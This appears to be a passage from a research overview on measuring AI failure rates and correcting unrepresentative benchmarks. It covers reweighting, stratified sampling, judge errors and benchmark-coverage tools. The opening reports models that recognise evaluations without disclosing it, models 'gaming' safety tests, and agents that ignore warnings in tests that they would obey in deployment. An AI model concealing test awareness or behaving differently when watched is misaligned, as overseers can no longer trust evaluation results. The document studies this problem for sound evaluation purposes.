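A model can recognise a test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview from a policy research institute, cites tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An evaluator who looked only for explicit statements would have concluded that awareness was falling.

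Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost nothing to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Such figures measure how often models recognise tests, but an evaluator needs to know how much that changes their behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs of awareness and linked them to a specific choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But it said little about whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. The audit would still be useful if awareness only made the model slightly more polite in those transcripts, but it would be badly misleading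 if awareness stopped the model from doing something dangerous.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied behaved worse in tests than in comparable production situations, so the tests made them look less safe than they were. The tasks were long, and in each the agent ran into a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide what to do. This gap is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that a model will behave better in a test and the test will understate the risk. According to OpenAI's research on metagaming, awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

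Hsu and Arnesen then found that telling models the task was an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling a model what the test was about changed its success rate substantially, up or down depending on whether the stated objective was correct. The production gap also tended to be largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective. For example, an agent might notice that it is in a test, assume the test measures how quickly it can fix a bug, and ignore a warning that it would have obeyed in deployment.

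The experiment is good evidence that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose affect its behaviour. Those beliefs may not explain the whole gap between test and production results, because matching a test to a real situation is difficult and the tests may just have been harder. Awareness of being tested can raise or lower scores, so an evaluator also can't correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is always somewhat worse than the score. For WildChat, a reasonable first step would be to remove the conversations that a model identifies as tests and measure how much its failure rates change, although those conversations probably also differ from the others in subject.

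## How far can an unrepresentative benchmark be corrected?

An evaluator who knows that a benchmark has the wrong mix of requests can still use it by counting some test items more than others. Pollsters usually do the same with answers when their sample has too many of some people and too few of others.

### Reweighting

Each item of type x gets the weight

w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

which is the type's share of real use divided by its share of the benchmark. In the invented example from the first section, real use was 50% writing, 40% advice and 10% coding, while the benchmark was 30%, 10% and 60%. If the benchmark has 1,000 items, the calculation for model A is:

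| | Items | Weight | Failures | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 300 | 1.67 | 3 | 5 |
| Advice | 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Coding | 600 | 0.17 | 12 | 2 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **20 (2.0%)** | **27 (2.7%)** |

The weighted rate of 2.7% is A's true failure rate in real use. The same weights lower model B's rate from 3.2% to 2.2%, so B now correctly ranks ahead of A.

The correction costs precision. A's five failures on advice account for 20 of its 27 weighted failures, so one more or one fewer would move the result by 0.4 percentage points. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

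(Σw)² / Σw²

where both sums run over all the items. Here the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 2,450, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,450, or about 408. Pinterest uses the same formula to monitor its estimates of how often people see content that breaks its rules, as Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*.

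For model A, even 408 is an overestimate, because its failures are concentrated in the type with the largest weight. The 95% margin of error on its weighted rate is about ±1.8 points, but the two models differ by only half a point. If the two models' failures are unrelated, it would take about 20,000 items with this mix to reduce the margin on that difference to half a point.

### When weights don't help

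Reweighting gives the right answer only if the evaluator knows p and the items within each type resemble real requests of that type.

A wrong p can restore the original mistake. If the evaluator believed that real use was 60% writing, 20% advice and 20% coding, the weighted rates would be 2.0% for A and 2.4% for B, and A would look better again. OpenAI's published shares give a reasonable p for ChatGPT in broad categories, but a company choosing a model for its own staff needs its own figures. The shares also go out of date. Williams and colleagues list several things that can change what people ask, including new applications, world events, seasons and changes to privacy rules.

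The second condition is harder to check, and when it doesn't hold, reweighting can make the estimate worse. Suppose the benchmark left out the easy advice requests, so that A failed on 12% of the advice items instead of 5%. The unweighted failure rate would be 2.7%, which happens to be correct because the shortage of advice items and their extra difficulty cancel out. Reweighting would raise it to 5.5%, twice the true rate. WildBench and AlignBench both have this problem because their items were selected for difficulty. In MixEval, the extra weight for "divorce" would go to the question about Elizabeth Taylor.

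Narrower types make the items within each type more alike, but they also leave fewer items per type. Eventually some types have none, so the formula divides by zero and no weight can make up for the missing items. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a weighted estimate is unbiased only if every input that can cause a failure has some chance of selection. Weights also can't add something the scoring leaves out. For example, the Oxford audit found that no benchmark measured help with checking answers.

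### Sampling risky requests on purpose

An uneven sample is useful if the evaluator makes it uneven on purpose and records how. *Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups (strata) and samples each at its own rate. To measure rare failures, the evaluator includes far more risky requests than their share of traffic would give, then gives each one less weight to compensate.

Imagine that software flags 1% of a chatbot's conversations as risky. The model misbehaves in 1 of every 200 flagged conversations and 1 of every 100,000 others, or about 6 per 100,000 overall. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain no failures at all 55% of the time. With 5,000 flagged conversations and 5,000 others, the evaluator can expect about 25. Flagged conversations are 1% of traffic but 50% of this sample, so each has a weight of 0.02, and 25 failures among them give an estimate of

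25 × 0.02 / 10,000 = 5 per 100,000

The missing 1 per 100,000 comes from the unflagged conversations, each of which has a weight of 1.98. The 5,000 in the sample usually contain no failures, which makes the estimate a little low. About 5% of the time they contain at least one, and each one adds nearly 20 per 100,000 to the estimate. The method is right on average, but an individual estimate can be far off if the software misses some of the risk.

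Williams and colleagues haven't yet tested stratified sampling in deployment simulation, but social media companies already use it. Meta's *Prevalence* describes sampling views of Facebook and Instagram posts more heavily where violations are more likely. Meta finds too few cases of the rarest violations to estimate their prevalence precisely, so it gives only an upper limit.

Pinterest has used a finer version every day for more than a year. The chance that the system draws a post depends on the post's views multiplied by its risk score. A small constant added to the score lets the system draw apparently harmless posts too. The score affects only which posts get checked, and a language model decides separately whether each one breaks the rules. If the risk scores become less accurate, the confidence interval usually widens, but the estimate doesn't become biased.

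Favouring cases with high risk scores can fail to improve an estimate if the scores are poor. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) tested several sampling methods on image and tabular classifiers. On breast cancer data, favouring high-risk cases did slightly worse than sampling at random. Dividing the cases into strata and then favouring risky ones within each made the estimate about as accurate as a random sample 1.65 times the size. But on a set of handwritten digits, the risk scores worked better without strata, so combining the two isn't always best.

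Chatbots pose a further difficulty because a new model may fail on requests that nobody considers risky. Calculator hacking, for example, can occur when someone asks for ordinary arithmetic. A sample full of requests about weapons and self-harm would contain fewer of these ordinary requests than a random sample of the same size.

### Searching for the inputs that cause failures

Kim and colleagues used failures to decide where to look. They wanted to measure failure rates around 1 in 100,000. Estimating such a rate with a standard error of a tenth of its size would take about 10 million random samples.

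One study used school mathematics problems with blanks for names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each problem. Its method samples some versions, records which ones the model gets wrong, and makes the names and numbers in those versions more likely to be drawn in the next round. After several rounds, it estimates the overall error rate by weighting each sampled version by its original probability divided by its new one, the same correction that p/q makes for types of request.

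The method worked because the failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. To reach the same precision, random sampling needed 156 times as many model runs as the method in the best case, but less than four times as many in another.

The method suits problems with a fixed set of blanks, known probabilities and answers that software can check, all of which conversations about a failing marriage lack. It is also hard to search for a failure that does not appear in the first few rounds, and the researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few errors.

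Sometimes a failure is rare because the model answers a particular prompt badly only once in many attempts. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, by Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), introduces a method for this case. It repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that the model's internal activity suggests are heading for the failure. Outsiders couldn't apply it to a closed model that they can use only through a public interface, and it doesn't help an evaluator decide which prompts to include.

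### Errors by the judge

None of these sampling methods corrects a judge that wrongly flags harmless answers. Dobi and colleagues give a simple formula. If the true rate is θ, the judge detects a share r of the real violations, and it wrongly flags a share f of everything else, the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ)

If 0.1% of items are violations and a judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the acceptable ones, about half of the violations it reports are false. Many chatbot failures are much rarer than 0.1%. OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If a different judge detected 90% of such cases but wrongly flagged one harmless reply in a thousand, it would report about 103 per 100,000.

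An evaluator who knows r and f can solve the formula for θ. But to correct a rate of a few per 100,000, the evaluator must know f to within about one in 100,000, which requires people to check a very large number of harmless replies. Pinterest's team therefore mainly tries to reduce false alarms, and has people re-examine the most influential cases when the measured rate jumps.

### Fitting a benchmark to known preferences

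When p is unknown, an evaluator may still know which models people prefer. In *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) used such preferences to set the weight of each test item. They call the method BenchAlign.

Each model i has a score xᵢₘ on each item m. The method gives every item a weight wₘ and computes the model's total,

sᵢ = Σ wₘ xᵢₘ

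It then adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ log(1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

over all pairs in which people prefer model i to model j. A pair contributes almost nothing to this sum if i scores well above j, and a lot if i scores well below. Once the weights are set, they can rank new models that nobody has compared yet.

The team applied this to about 4,400 models from a public leaderboard, with 21,065 questions from tests such as GPQA and MATH. It learned the weights from the smaller models and tested them on those with 70 billion parameters or more. The figures show how often each scoring method put a pair of these large models in the preferred order, where guessing would give 50%.

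| Target preferences | Equal weights | Best single task | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 54.2% | 67.5% | 77.8% |
| Helpfulness (GPT2) | 48.0% | 62.1% | 62.0% |
| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 55.9% | 69.4% | 77.4% |
| Honesty (DPA) | 56.7% | 67.9% | 74.6% |

In three of the four rows, the learned weights did much better than counting every question equally, and clearly better than picking the one task that best matched the preferences. In the other row, they did no better than picking that task. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that a benchmark must already have some relationship with the preferences.

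But Gutierrez and colleagues simulated these preferences instead of asking people to choose between the models. They used the reward models ArmoRM, GPT2 and DPA to score each model's answers to IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions such as word limits. "Helpfulness" here therefore means a reward model's rating of how well a model handles formatting exercises. The team acknowledges that reward models may not capture the variety of human preferences, and repeated the tests with four more reward models.

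Fitting the weights to real votes would build in the voters' biases. If the votes came from a site where 60% of requests are about code, they would tend to favour model A in the invented example, and the fitted weights would favour similar models even if the benchmark had started with the right mix. Weights fitted to Chatbot Arena could likewise reward whatever correlates with its voters' liking for bulleted lists. Agreement with the Arena would then no longer be independent evidence for the benchmark, because the fitting had produced it.

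The learned weights also can't be interpreted as p/q. The formula allows negative weights, which would lower a model's score for a correct answer. The weighted total isn't a failure rate for any group of users and is best treated as a prediction of a ranking.

BenchAlign also needs a lot of data. Without special selection, it needed about 1,000 models and 5,000 questions to get good results, whereas the Arena votes that Jung and colleagues analysed covered 53 models. As few as 20 models were enough when the researchers picked the best group with hindsight, but they found no way to identify such a group in advance. Reducing the number of questions was easier, and 1,500 well-chosen ones worked about as well as the full set. Gutierrez and colleagues point out that someone who already has a reliable ranking may not need the benchmark. The case for BenchAlign is strongest when a company has compared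 many older models on its own work and wants a quick first guess about new ones.

### Looking for gaps before using a benchmark

Before trying to correct a benchmark, an evaluator can check whether it contains any of the relevant requests. *BenchBrowser* provides a search for this that takes about five seconds. The evaluator describes a use in plain words, and a language model writes three sample test questions for it. The tool then finds the most similar questions among about 70,000 items from more than 20 benchmark collections, and a second language-model step removes those that are clearly off topic.

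Ten language-technology practitioners checked the results for 71 uses, making 4,260 judgments. For the unusual uses that practitioners had suggested, these reviewers rated the items' relevance at 0.70 out of 1 on average, close to the LLM judge's 0.67. For uses that already had a dedicated benchmark, the reviewers' average was 0.58 and the judge's was 0.88, so the automatic ratings can be much too high.

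Coverage varied widely between similar requests. When the researchers searched for items about writing a function in Python, the judge rated 86.7% of the results fully relevant, compared with 28.6% for Java and 10% for Go. A company that writes Go might therefore learn little about its own work from a model's excellent "coding" score. Stories were covered more evenly, from 75.9% for fantasy to 51.7% for historical fiction. These percentages describe search results, so they don't translate directly into q, but low ones are a warning that q may be close to zero.

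The researchers also tested whether eight models ranked in a similar order on different items about the same subject. Sometimes they did, and sometimes the order was nearly reversed. Models that did best on multiple-choice questions about Hinduism could be among the worst at completing passages about it. A search for "solving puzzles" returned both a task about counting coloured objects and a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword. Giving those two items the same type and weight would be a mistake, even if the estimate of that type's share of real use were accurate.

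*BenchBrowser* finds gaps in a benchmark but doesn't fill them or measure how much they matter. Someone still has to write the missing items and find out how often people make such requests.

### Newer logs that people agree to share

The most direct way to fill the gaps is to collect new conversations with users' consent. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with long conversations, tool use and several sessions with the same person, all of which WildChat lacks.

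Roy Chowdhury and Garimella showed that researchers can get ChatGPT histories by paying ordinary users for them. Recruiting a random sample of the population would reduce the bias in who takes part, but it would cost more than recruiting through an online job site, and people with the most sensitive histories could still refuse.

Privacy gets harder to protect as the logs become more complete, because a year of someone's conversations reveals more than a single chat, and an agent's logs may include other people's emails. Nobody can recall a public dataset once others have downloaded it. It would be safer to keep the logs on a secure server, let researchers run models on them there, and release only failure rates. That would also keep the prompts out of training data, but outsiders couldn't read the conversations to check the judge's decisions.

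### Figures that only developers can provide

Developers could publish the share of use in each category without publishing any conversations. OpenAI's Signals already gives shares for broad categories of ChatGPT use, but a category such as "practical guidance" combines tutoring with health advice, and models may fail at very different rates on the two. Shares by subject, language and use of tools would be much more useful for weighting benchmark results. Pinterest's system can break down a single daily sample by country and other characteristics, so the extra detail needn't require a separate study each time.

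Very narrow categories can reveal information about individuals, for example if only a few people in a country ask about a rare disease in a minority language. Developers can merge or withhold small categories, but this hides the uses that benchmarks tend to miss. Companies may also be unwilling to let competitors see what their customers do. Pinterest keeps its actual violation rates for sensitive policies confidential and reports mostly relative changes. Without independent access, outsiders would have to trust the developer's definitions and its choice of which traffic to leave out.

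Validating public data against private data gives outsiders an estimate of how wrong their results are likely to be. OpenAI did this with WildChat, and Williams et al. and Sheahan and Carroll both want other companies to do the same. If a public log gave twice the real rate of some failure for several models in a row, an outside researcher could reasonably halve the result for the next one. The correction would need regular checks, because it could stop working when the product or its users changed.

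This discloses less about users than releasing logs does, since only totals leave the company. But software, and perhaps staff, still examine private conversations for a purpose some users may not expect. OpenAI removed identifying information and left out users who had opted out. It is also expensive. Sheahan and Carroll needed at least about 200,000 conversations for each model for the production rates alone. A company that publishes such a comparison also has to reveal how often its models misbehave, or at least enough for others to estimate it.

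### Saying what a score describes

The easiest improvement is to state which population a score describes. Meta says that its prevalence figures cover the parts of Facebook and Instagram that account for more than 90% of views, and that they exclude private messages. A similar label for WildBench might read: "English requests from a free chatbot on Hugging Face in 2023 and 2024, in conversations of up to five turns, without toxic requests or any that three models all rated easy." Adding this label would take almost no effort and raise no privacy concerns.

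Official guidance is starting to ask evaluators to state what their results cover. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* encourages them to say whether an accuracy figure refers to the benchmark's own questions or to a larger population of similar ones. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of public bodies from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude, read some of the test items themselves, and check automatic grading against human judgments on a representative sample.

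Labeling a benchmark's limits doesn't correct its score, and a developer with a flattering result has little reason to make the label prominent. Rules could help with disclosure. The network notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations under its safety chapter to demonstrate external validity. But the network's own advice is mainly about capability tests, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a particular way, which many safety benchmarks are meant to measure.
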